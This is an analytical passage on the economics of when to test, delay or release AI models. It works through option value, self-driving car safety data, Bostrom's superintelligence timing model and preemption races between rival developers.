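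An exception arises when the model or its safeguards improve during the delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, includes this as a separate reason to postpone an action. Suppose that testing finds nothing, but engineers use the time to build a monitoring system that cuts the harm from a flaw from 600 to 400. Waiting is then worth 100 − 0.1 × 400 − 15 = 45, a little more than the 40 from releasing now. The developer should count this gain separately, because waiting without the engineering work would not produce it.

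Information is worth nothing to a developer that will release the model whatever the tests find. The developer takes the loss from the delay and still releases every flaw, so waiting is worth 40 − 15 = 25. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) argues more generally that the prospect of learning shouldn't affect a choice if nothing the decision-maker learns could show the choice to be wrong. If nobody in the company can name a result that would stop the release, the tests may still help with documentation or planning repairs, but they don't justify waiting to decide.

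Poor tests can cause the same problem even in a company that takes test results seriously. In the example, a failed test should stop the release only if it raises the chance of a flaw above one in six, where the expected harm exceeds the gain of 100. If the tests reject more than about 44% of sound models, so many failures are false alarms that the chance of a flaw stays below one in six even after a failure. The developer should then release the model whatever the result, so waiting for the tests gains nothing.

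In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies option theory to companies deciding whether to install AI systems. He repeats a warning from earlier research that taking a decision in steps doesn't automatically create an option. The company also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. Many postponed releases may lack a real decision, because the developer has told customers that the model is coming and treats the tests as a formality. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, leaves competition out of his model, so his results are of little use for judging how long a developer can wait when it has a rival.

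Waiting has value only if the harm is hard to undo, because otherwise the developer could release the model, watch for trouble and reverse any mistake. McDonald and Siegel noted that waiting would have no value if the firm could always get its money back. Most releases are partly reversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, compensate some of its victims and repair some of the damage, so L should include only the harm that remains and the cost of the repairs.

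Delay can also do irreversible harm. Governments that postpone action on climate change keep the money they would have spent, but the planet keeps warming while they study the problem. The OECD chapter treats this as a case with irreversible losses on both sides. If people would suffer lasting harm without an AI system, the developer should include that harm in D.

### When the probability and the harm are guesses

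Developers seldom have good estimates of p and L. A new model may differ from every earlier one in the respect that matters, and the worst kinds of harm may never have happened. Someone who wants to release can therefore make the case by picking suitable numbers. In the original example, lowering p from 10% to 3% reverses the answer, and people meeting before the tests may have no evidence to favor one figure over the other.

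Refining the option value won't help much if the basic figures are wrong. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which accounting for uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth, such as how to count its benefits to the rest of the world. In deciding whether to release an AI system, too, the amount of harm a flaw could do will often matter more than any improvement in the formula.

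Instead of asking for one value of p, the developer can work out how high p would have to be to justify the delay:

break-even p = D / (d × (L − G))

With the original figures, the threshold is 15 / (0.8 × 500) = 3.75%. A team that can't agree whether the chance of a flaw is 5% or 20% can still agree to test first, because both are above the threshold. The threshold rises to about 9.4% if L is only 300, and falls to about 0.65% if L is 3,000. Reporting all three thresholds shows decision-makers what they would have to believe about L and the chance of a flaw to release now.

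The next step is to try the extreme values of p and L. Suppose the team thinks p could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and L anywhere from 300 to 3,000. In the table, if the developer tests first and the model passes, the developer releases it.

| p | L | Release now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 94 | 82.2 | Release now |
| 20% | 300 | 40 | 57 | Test first |
| 2% | 3,000 | 40 | 71.4 | Test first |
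| 20% | 3,000 | −500 | −51 | Do neither |

In the last row, testing first is far better than releasing now, as the rule predicts, but it still loses money on average, because even a model that passes has almost a 5% chance of a flaw that costs 3,000. Shelving the model at once is worth 0, which is better than both. The rule only compares testing first with releasing now, so a developer should always check that the better of the two is worth more than not releasing at all. In this case, waiting would be worthwhile if the tests found more than about 89% of flaws.

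Averages can hide the risk in that row. If the first and last rows are equally likely, the average p is 11% and the average L is 1,650, which gives a saving from finding flaws of about 136. Calculating the saving for each row and then averaging gives about 234, because the high probability and the severe harm occur together. Developers should therefore estimate p and L as pairs. This matters most if the same trait, such as greater independence from users, makes a model both more likely to misbehave and more damaging when it does.

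A developer with little experience of a type of model has more to learn from a short delay than one that has released many like it, because its estimate of the risk rests on less evidence. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, to which the investor adds one marble after each new observation. Suppose one developer estimates a 10% chance of a flaw because one of ten similar models was flawed, and another makes the same estimate because ten of a hundred were. If the next model proves flawed, the first developer's estimate rises to about 18%, but the second's rises only to about 11%.

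A report to the decision-makers should give the break-even value of p, the range of p and L that the team considers plausible, and the best choice at each end of that range. It should also say who supplied each estimate. If testing first is best across most of the range and worse by only about 12 elsewhere, as in the first row, the developer can choose it without settling on a single number. If the best choice changes in the middle of the range, the developer should spend its first days of testing on whichever estimate the choice depends on.

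## Counting what delay costs

A developer who uses the testing rule has to estimate D, the cost of delay. It's easy to set D too low, because a company's accounts show only the lost revenue, not the benefits that users missed or the problems the company could have discovered sooner.

### What goes into the cost

When a release is delayed, users lose the added benefit of the new system over the best one they already have. Suppose a model would save two million people an hour each per week compared with their current tools, and an hour is worth $20 to them. A six-week delay then costs them $240 million, or more if it also pushes back every later model. For a system that detects disease, the developer would count the patients seen during the delay and the share whose treatment the system would have changed.

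A company can estimate lost revenue by forecasting its sales with a release today and with a delayed release, then adding up the gap until the two forecasts meet. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue of $6.75 billion a month by 10%, a six-week delay would have cost the company about $930 million, minus the cost of serving the extra customers.

A lead over rivals is worth more than the sales it brings, because it also lets a developer pause later without falling behind. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes a front-runner that uses its lead to take extra precautions until a competitor catches up. A developer that uses up its lead retesting a fairly harmless model has less time to pause if its next model turns out to be dangerous. A developer should therefore count how many days of its lead a delay would use up, and consider whether those days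 would be more useful for a later model.

Delay also postpones what the developer would learn from real use. If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it. The developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. Automated tests can run that many, but they cover only the kinds of conversation that the testers thought of. To estimate what the missing knowledge is worth, the developer can ask what it would change in the product, and how much harm that change would prevent if it came some weeks earlier.

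Finally, customers may switch to a less careful developer during the delay. Suppose 500,000 people switch for an average of six months, and the rival's model causes one more serious incident per 100,000 users each month. The delay then leads to 30 extra incidents. The difference in harm is the hardest of these figures to estimate, and most developers probably believe they are the careful one. If customers would have kept using an older model instead of switching, the delay doesn't cause these extra incidents.

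### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Road traffic is a good worked example because governments already count the deaths that a better driver might prevent. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked how many lives the country would lose by keeping self-driving cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

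Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, whether people drove more, and whether ordinary cars became safer too. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of them. Over shorter periods, earlier sales saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The institute's own summary, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), sets out two of the scenarios:

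| | Sales begin in 2020 | Sales begin in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths here, but very little of the difference comes from the early cars. Cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of all miles would save 185 lives a year, compared with more than 26,000 for cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles. In a rough reconstruction that assumes adoption and safety rise linearly and deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year, launching early also saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting, but only about 7% of them before 2035. It takes decades to replace the cars people drive, so an early start mainly means that more safe cars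 are on the road later.

The result depends on assumptions about adoption and improvement. RAND describes its model as a way to work out what follows from a user's assumptions, not as a forecast. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn mostly by driving and so would improve slowly until many people owned one. They acknowledged that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, but thought this implausible.

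Kalra also warned that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right time to launch was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

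### What the crash data show

The improvement that Kalra and Groves thought implausible seems to have happened, at least in some cities. By March 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. In RAND's scenario for waiting, nearly perfect cars arrived in 2040. Waymo's cars reached a similar standard on serious crashes about fifteen years earlier, after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

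The comparison would change a good deal if cars became nearly perfect by 2025 under either policy. In the rough reconstruction, launching in 2020 and waiting until 2025 would each save about 800,000 lives by 2070. That assumes, as RAND did, that people adopt nearly perfect cars faster. If they don't, launching in 2020 would still save about 130,000 more lives than waiting.

It is also unclear whether more driving makes the cars much safer. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Quartz (2026) gives the figure as 93% after 220 million. The extra miles made the estimate more certain but hardly changed it. However, Waymo was expanding into new conditions during that time, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes its claim that performance held up as conditions changed. The cars may therefore have improved somewhat even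 though the figure stayed steady.

The 94% reduction represents 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and about 50 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes where human drivers would have averaged 1.2, but human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Two hundred million miles are far too few to compare deaths, the measure RAND used. According to Quartz, the cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record provides little evidence about safety on rural highways at night.

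Waymo learned at least some of this while its cars were carrying passengers on public streets. RAND compared selling cars to everyone early with doing so late. Waymo instead ran a small fleet in chosen cities and could recall its cars, so its record is better evidence for that kind of limited release than for either of RAND's policies.

### When use itself teaches

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) works out what a regulator should do if people can discover a technology's harms only by using it. In each of two periods, society can adopt the technology fully, partly or not at all. Full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage h, which is larger than b. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period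 equals the level of adoption, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

Suppose first that society can abandon the technology later. Full adoption is worth b − μh on average in the first period. If the technology proves harmless, it yields b again in the second period, which counts for a fraction δ of the first. If it proves harmful, the regulator withdraws it and gets nothing. Adopting is therefore worthwhile when:

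b − μh + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b / (h + δb)

Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the last denominator, but his derivation gives a plus. With b = 1, h = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25%. A regulator who learns from use should adopt if the chance is below about 39%. At 27%, the first period loses 0.08 on average but the second is worth about 0.66, so the regulator should accept the loss to find out whether the system is harmful.

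The answer changes if society can't reduce its use of the technology later, even after a regulator discovers the harm. Under Gans's equations, the best level of adoption is then a little under half the full level when the chance of harm is 27%. At 20%, where a regulator who could learn nothing would adopt fully, the best level is about 69%. Irreversibility therefore leads an optimistic regulator to adopt less, but a moderately pessimistic one should still try the technology on a limited scale.

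Gans contrasts this with earlier work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who assumed that harms become known over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In that case, nobody needs to adopt early to learn about the harms, and if adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should wait.

Testing before release can reveal some harms, but others appear only after wide use. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, but a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Experts can test whether an AI model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, and nobody would want to learn this from real use, but no laboratory can test whether students write worse essays after having a chatbot for three years.

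Gans probably overstates how much use the regulator needs. He assumes that 10% adoption gives a 10% chance of discovering a harm. But if a fault occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a small release will almost certainly reveal it, and adding a hundred million users will harm more people while revealing little more. His assumption fits slow or indirect harms, such as job losses, better. His argument is also about harms that society can survive and correct. He mentions automation, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats fears of catastrophe as mostly about more advanced AI.

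### Buyers who wait for something better

Businesses that buy AI have their own reason to delay, since the model they install today may soon be out of date. Tewari compares three choices: deploying a system fully, running a limited pilot, and waiting. With some of his symbols changed, faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now when:

k × q > ρ × (k + g)

Here k is the firm's present skill in using AI, g is the skill it would gain by running a full system, q is the chance that adopting later will be profitable, and ρ is the share of future improvements that today's system could absorb without an expensive rebuild.

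Tewari's illustrative values are k = 0.8 and g = 0.2. If the system could absorb only 20% of future improvements, the condition holds whenever q is above 25%. If it could absorb 80%, q would have to exceed 100%, so faster progress never favors waiting. A firm that can easily swap one model for another therefore has little reason to wait.

The condition describes how the comparison shifts, but a firm may still do best by acting now. In one of Tewari's examples, when ρ is 20%, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. When ρ is 80%, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The pilot beats waiting only if the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so a polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing lasting has little value.

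The model is about buyers, who can wait while others improve the technology. It doesn't justify a developer holding back a release, because the developer has to do some of the improving. It is still useful to a developer forecasting the sales it would lose by delaying. If many of its customers find it expensive to change models and expect a much better one soon, they may put off buying anyway, in which case a month's delay would cost the developer less than forecast.

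### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

A common objection to pauses is that progress arrives all at once when they end. In Bostrom's version, a pause stops the development of new AI systems while computer hardware and algorithms keep improving. This creates a large unused reserve, often called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers use it to advance explosively, and society has had no chance to get used to weaker systems in between.

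A pause in training can lead to a sudden jump afterwards only if computing power keeps growing or algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that the available computing power doubles every year, and that better algorithms also double what each computer can achieve. Developers could then train a model with four times as much effective computing power after a one-year pause, but only 17% more after six weeks, the length of Anthropic's training delay. If algorithms didn't improve during the year, the increase would only be twofold. If companies also stopped adding computers, there would be no jump.

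Computing power would probably keep growing for a while during a pause, because developers have already committed to paying for much of it and suppliers don't stop building when one customer pauses. If the pause lasted several years, though, developers would have less new revenue to spend on chips, and orders would fall. It is harder to judge how much algorithms would improve. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but they need large training runs to find out which ideas work at full scale, and a pause would forbid those runs.

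There is little evidence on either side, since no pause has yet stopped the whole industry. Bostrom lists the overhang as one of many ways a pause could backfire but doesn't estimate its size. Even in the worst case, developers would only catch up with where they would have been without the pause, but several generations of improvement could reach the public within months. Whether that sudden jump is worse than steady progress depends on how much safety researchers achieve during the pause.

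A smaller version of the problem arises when a developer delays only the release. If it holds back a finished model for six months while training the next one on schedule, users may have hardly any time with the first model before the second replaces it. Outsiders would then have little chance to find faults that the two models share before the second is released. The developer can avoid this by delaying the next model as well, or by giving some outsiders early access to the one it is holding back.

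### Deaths while the world waits

Bostrom's main argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks it could cure diseases and reverse aging, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, therefore raises average life expectancy if:

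(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay in years is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

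If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is a little over three years. In the first year, research lowers the risk by four percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes, so waiting is worthwhile. Immediate launch is best if the risk starts at only 5% and falls by a fifth each year, or if it starts at 20% but falls by only a twentieth. In both cases, the first year of research would lower the risk by only one point, which is less than the share of people who would die during that year.

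Bostrom adds several complications, such as giving less weight to years far in the future and assuming that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists. Under many of his assumptions, the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

One objection is that averages don't show who bears the losses. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk could also represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple formula would justify killing 97 out of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. His later models make this result less extreme by giving extra years less weight when a life is already long.

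The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the launch risk only with other threats to humanity as a whole. Bostrom summarizes its rule as waiting until safety is improving no faster than those other threats accumulate. If they amount to 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and a 20% launch risk falls by a fifth each year, the rule implies waiting about 17 years instead of three. Most of the disagreement about speed may therefore come from whose lives people count.

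Bostrom calculates that older people gain the most from speed, but some of them still reject it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that the race will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation counts only existing people, and he told a critic that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

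The daily death toll can overstate the cost of delaying an ordinary release. About seven million people die every six weeks. To count those deaths as a cost of holding back one model for six weeks, a developer would have to show that the delay postpones a cure by that long and that the cure would have reached those people. For most models, the developer couldn't show either of these things.

### When delay is the more dangerous choice

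Delay puts people in danger when whatever they use in the meantime is already hurting them. Waymo estimated in 2026 that its cars, driving four million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking them off the road for six weeks would lead to about five more such crashes if the passengers went back to average human drivers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, and tests during those six weeks would have an 80% chance of finding it. Withdrawing the cars would then be expected to prevent more crashes than it causes only if the fault would otherwise cause more than about 65 serious crashes. A fault that Waymo would notice after two or three crashes doesn't justify withdrawing them, but one that could affect every car on the same day might.

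Delay is likely to do harm when a new model repairs a dangerous flaw in one that people are already using. The flawed model stays in use for each extra week of testing, unless the developer can withdraw it or fix it some other way. Delay is also likely to do harm when attackers are already exploiting weaknesses that a new model could help defenders find, but only if the defenders can get access to the model and have the staff to make the repairs.

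When only real use can reveal a model's remaining faults, the developer should release it on a small scale instead of waiting, provided the developer can notice harm quickly and withdraw the model before the harm spreads. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer should look for a better test than real use.

A less careful rival can make delay dangerous too, but only if customers would switch to the rival's product and it would do them or others more harm than the developer's own. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival and the customers, and say which harms its own safeguards would have prevented.

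## Allowing for a rival who may release first

A rival that expects a developer to spend six weeks on tests may bring its own release forward, and the developer may then cut its tests short to stay ahead. Economists call this a preemption game. Each firm would like to wait but also wants to release first, so neither can choose a date without predicting the other's.

### How the race brings the release forward

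*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two identical firms that can each adopt a new technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out their argument for the case where the technology's cost falls over time. The argument works backward from the second firm's decision.

Once one firm has adopted the technology, the other can no longer be first, so it adopts on the date that earns it the most. Those earnings are the follower's payoff. The first firm can predict that date and calculate what it would earn by adopting first at any earlier time, which is the leader's payoff. At the start the technology is so expensive that the leader earns less than the follower, but later the leader earns more.

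Suppose one firm plans to adopt on the best date for a leader. The other firm would do better to take the lead by adopting a day earlier. The first firm can anticipate this and move a day earlier still. The undercutting stops at the earliest date on which leader and follower earn the same, because before then neither firm wants to be first. One firm adopts on that date and the other follows later, and each is equally likely to be the leader.

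Qi applies this argument to AI releases in a preprint without peer review. In the numerical example, a model's quality after development time t is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Future income loses value at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, which suggests that a unit is about a year. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market for good, and the second gets 30%:

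leader's payoff = 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

The follower's payoff has the same form, with 0.3 in place of 0.7 and the follower's release date in place of t. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, when quality has reached 91% and further improvement no longer makes up for lost time. If the leader has already released, the follower also chooses 2.40 and gets a payoff of 0.215.

| Date of first release | Leader earns | Follower earns | Each earns if both release on that date |
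|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 0.38 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| 2.40 | 0.501 | 0.215 | 0.358 |

The first release comes at time 0.38, when the leader and the follower earn the same. If a unit of time is a year, the leader releases a model of 32% quality after less than five months, instead of waiting 29 months.

Racing harms the firms themselves, because each earns 0.215 instead of the 0.358 it would earn if both had to wait until 2.40. Intending to wait isn't enough, because a firm that released just before 2.40 would earn 0.501 and leave the other with 0.215.

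A smaller advantage for the first firm makes the race less severe. If the first firm gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, the first release comes at about 1.05 and each firm earns 0.322.

Qi puts the best release date for society at 2.64, assuming that a release causes harm equal to (1 − quality)². That is only slightly later than a firm without a rival would choose, and two firms that had to wait until then would still earn 0.357 each. In this example, the race causes nearly all the damage, and the firms' indifference to the harm they cause adds very little. However, under this formula, a better model is a safer one. Extra months of development can also make an AI model more capable of doing harm, in which case waiting would help only if the developer spent the time on safety.

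There is limited evidence that real companies race in this way. Hoppe describes a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers in the 1960s. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt a new kind of printing press, as one would expect if rivalry had been speeding up adoption. But a study of machine tools in Britain found little evidence that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

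### Why the two firms would not release together

Qi claims that both firms release at 0.38, but the example's payoffs contradict this. If both release at 0.38, each gets 0.153, but a firm that expects its rival to release then would get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. Qi even calculates 0.38 by assuming that the second firm waits until 2.40. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) likewise ranks simultaneous investment below both leading and following. So in the example, one firm releases early and the other follows about two years later.

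This changes the estimate of how much the race harms the public. Qi calculates a total value to society of −0.587 when both firms release at 0.38, compared with 0.705 at the best date. If one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, only one of the two models is unfinished, and the same formula gives about 0.06, still far below the value at the best date.

Qi also predicts that AI releases will cluster, because both firms release at once. The main evidence is that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models in November 2025. Qi says they did so within six days, but the dates in the preprint run from November 12 to 24. The two-firm game doesn't produce joint releases, so this cluster can't confirm it.

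Firms can enter in clusters when there are more than two of them. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows how this works with three. If being second is much better than being third, the race for second place is intense and the second firm enters early. The first firm would then have the market to itself only briefly, so no firm pays the extra cost of entering sooner, and the first two enter together. This happens when successive entrants earn similar profits. AI companies may also release at similar times for simpler reasons, such as getting the same new chips in the same months.

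A firm that has lost the race may still rush, even though in theory it can take its time because nobody can overtake it again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. The race was short and artificial, and the central findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on a beaten rival to slow down.

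### Whether the first firm keeps its customers

Qi's leader keeps 70% of the market forever with a model of 32% quality, even after a rival releases one of 91% quality. That is hard to believe when leading models now hold first place for a median of about seven weeks. Suppose instead that the leader has 70% of the market while it is alone, but a smaller share once the better model arrives. With everything else unchanged, the results are:

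| Share the leader keeps after the better model arrives | First release | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.215 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.286 |
| 50% | 1.85 | 0.358 |
| 40% | Neither firm wants to be first | Depends on who gives in |

If the leader keeps half of the market instead of 70%, the first release comes almost a year and a half later. A developer deciding whether to hurry should therefore estimate how many early customers would stay after a better product appears, which is much more informative than how many it would win on launch day.

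*State of AI* (2026) examined usage of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, and found that most groups of new users shrank quickly. But about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. *State of AI* attributes this to users finding the first model that could do a particular job and building their systems around it. No group of Llama 4 Maverick users lasted this way. If that explanation is right, a developer gains little lasting benefit from releasing a model before it can do anything new.

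OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its users may be less loyal than companies that buy directly from one developer. A business that has tested a model thoroughly may keep it after a stronger one appears. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found older models still in use alongside newer ones and suggested this as a reason, but lacked the data to show it.

Individuals seem less loyal. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more. The sample leaned toward people who know technology well, and they probably switch more readily than others.

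A rival's release may not take customers from other developers. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly drew users from competing models, while others mainly brought in new users. He also found that use of a new model settles within weeks, so a developer can soon tell which kind of release it faces.

These estimates can change a decision about testing. In the original example of the testing rule, a rival certain to release during the delay made releasing at once (worth 40) better than testing first (worth 28.2). If half of the business lost to the rival comes back, testing first is worth 46.6, so the developer should test even if it is certain to come second.

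### When both firms can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm gains little by going first, both firms may be able to wait and adopt together late. Qi's example rules this out, because a firm that releases an instant before its rival gets 70% of the market instead of 50%. But few customers would commit permanently to a supplier because its model came out an hour earlier.

Suppose instead that each month of lead moves one percentage point of the market from the follower to the leader. Up to about 1.37 years of development, another month improves a model enough to make up for the lost customers. After that it doesn't, so a firm whose rival has released should release its own model at once. If it can do so the same day, the rival gains no lead by releasing first. Releasing before 1.37 years would give a firm at most about 0.33, less than the 0.358 that each firm gets if both wait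 until 2.40 years.

Both firms can therefore wait, provided each expects the other to, but this depends on how quickly they can respond to a release. If a firm needed two months to respond, its rival could release two months early, win 52% of the market and earn 0.371. That is only slightly more than 0.358, but it is enough to restart the undercutting. A developer that wants its rivals to wait should therefore have a tested model ready to release, and tell them so.

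Firms also know less about each other than these games assume. According to Hoppe, Hendricks found that uncertainty about a rival's ability to innovate tends to delay the first adoption. A developer may therefore make a race worse by announcing that its next model is nearly finished, if this convinces a rival that little time is left.

### Whether more competitors mean earlier release

Qi argues that more competitors make the first release come earlier. The leader gets 70% of the market however many rivals it has, and the others divide the remaining 30%. With three firms, each follower gets only 15%, so being second is much less attractive and the first release comes at about 0.17. With four firms, it comes at about 0.11.

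This result assumes that the leader keeps its 70% share, so a new competitor takes customers only from the other followers. If the third firm took customers from both existing firms in proportion to their size, the leader would have about 54% and each follower 23%. The first release would stay at 0.38, because in this model the date depends only on the ratio of the leader's share to a follower's. If the shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, the first release would come later, at about 0.47.

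Other economic models give reasons to doubt Qi's conclusion. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, found that in a market where firms compete through how much they produce, adding competitors beyond two does not make the first entry happen sooner. In *Investment in oligopoly under uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2009), the first of three firms invests later than the first of two, though earlier than a firm with no rivals. A third firm can delay the first by making the second hurry, which leaves the first less time alone in the market. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that more laboratories make each one race harder in a game where a catastrophe at one would ruin them all.

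It is also harder to predict who will go first when there are several competitors. When two unequal firms race, the more efficient one moves first. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) gives an example with three firms in which a less efficient firm moves before a more efficient one. A developer that watches only its strongest rival may therefore miss the one about to release.

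Qi infers from the claim about numbers what the preprint calls a "concentration paradox": having fewer AI companies would make releases safer, so competition authorities that encourage new entrants could increase the danger. But Qi's measure of social value doesn't include prices, so customers in the model lose nothing when companies merge. In a real market, fewer companies usually means higher prices, and customers who distrust a careless developer have fewer alternatives.

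Even if more competitors did lead to earlier releases, limiting their number would be a crude remedy. In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard produces the best release date while both firms keep competing. Qi is less favorable to mandatory waiting periods, which can backfire if developers have to stop improving a model while they wait. The evidence that more competitors lead to earlier releases is mixed, so the possibility is a weak reason to allow a merger that would otherwise harm customers.

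### When it pays to be second

A developer that releases second can learn from the first developer's mistakes. Hoppe describes a game in which nobody knows whether a new technology will succeed until one firm adopts it. Both firms race to be first if success is likely, but each waits for the other to take the risk if success is unlikely enough. A slightly lower chance of success can leave both firms better off because it stops them racing. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) also finds that firms either race or wait for each other when the first to invest gains market share and the second gains information.

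The testing example shows how much the information can be worth. A rival is again certain to release first and take 40 of the developer's 100. Suppose that both models have the same flaws, and that any serious flaw comes to light in the rival's model before the developer releases its own. The developer then releases its model only if it is sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 60 − 15 = 39. This is far more than the 28.2 it gets if it learns nothing from the rival, and almost as much as the 40 it gets by releasing now. If the rival took only 30, waiting would be worth 48, which is better than releasing now.

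The second developer learns only about flaws that the two models share, and only if users notice them in time. It learns most when the products are similar. After Microsoft's chatbot began insulting people, Google had about five weeks to check whether Bard would do the same before opening it to the public. Google would have learned much less about its own chatbot from a fault in how a rival stored passwords.

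The second developer can also learn from the first one's users what they use the product for, what they complain about and what they will pay for, without having to attract users of its own first. Nobody can say how much of Anthropic's later success with businesses came from watching people use ChatGPT before it released Claude, but a developer that waits should at least collect this information.

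Evidence from other industries is fairly encouraging for companies that enter a market second. Hoppe reports that Golder and Tellis examined 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier research had overstated pioneers' success because it left out many of the failures. In a study of two types of medicine, second entrants overtook pioneers by introducing better products.

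Waiting for a rival to release first also has drawbacks. If every developer waits, a useful system may stay unreleased even though nobody is still testing it. When one developer finally releases, the others learn about flaws from the harm to its users, so the public would be better off if testing had found those flaws first.

A developer that decides to be second should also limit how long it waits. Lilien and Yoon studied 112 new industrial products in France and found that followers did better the earlier they entered. Before postponing, the developer should list what it expects to learn from the rival's release and how soon, and set a date for reviewing its decision. If the rival's model has been in wide use for a month and the developer has learned nothing relevant, another month of watching will probably add little, and the developer should decide whether to release based on its own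 tests.

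## Stopping when rivals may not stop

A developer can learn from a rival's failed release only if the failure leaves the developer in business. Many people who build AI worry about a disaster that would ruin every company at once, such as losing control of a system that improves itself. Stopping does little to protect a developer from such a disaster unless its rivals stop too.

### How far two firms go

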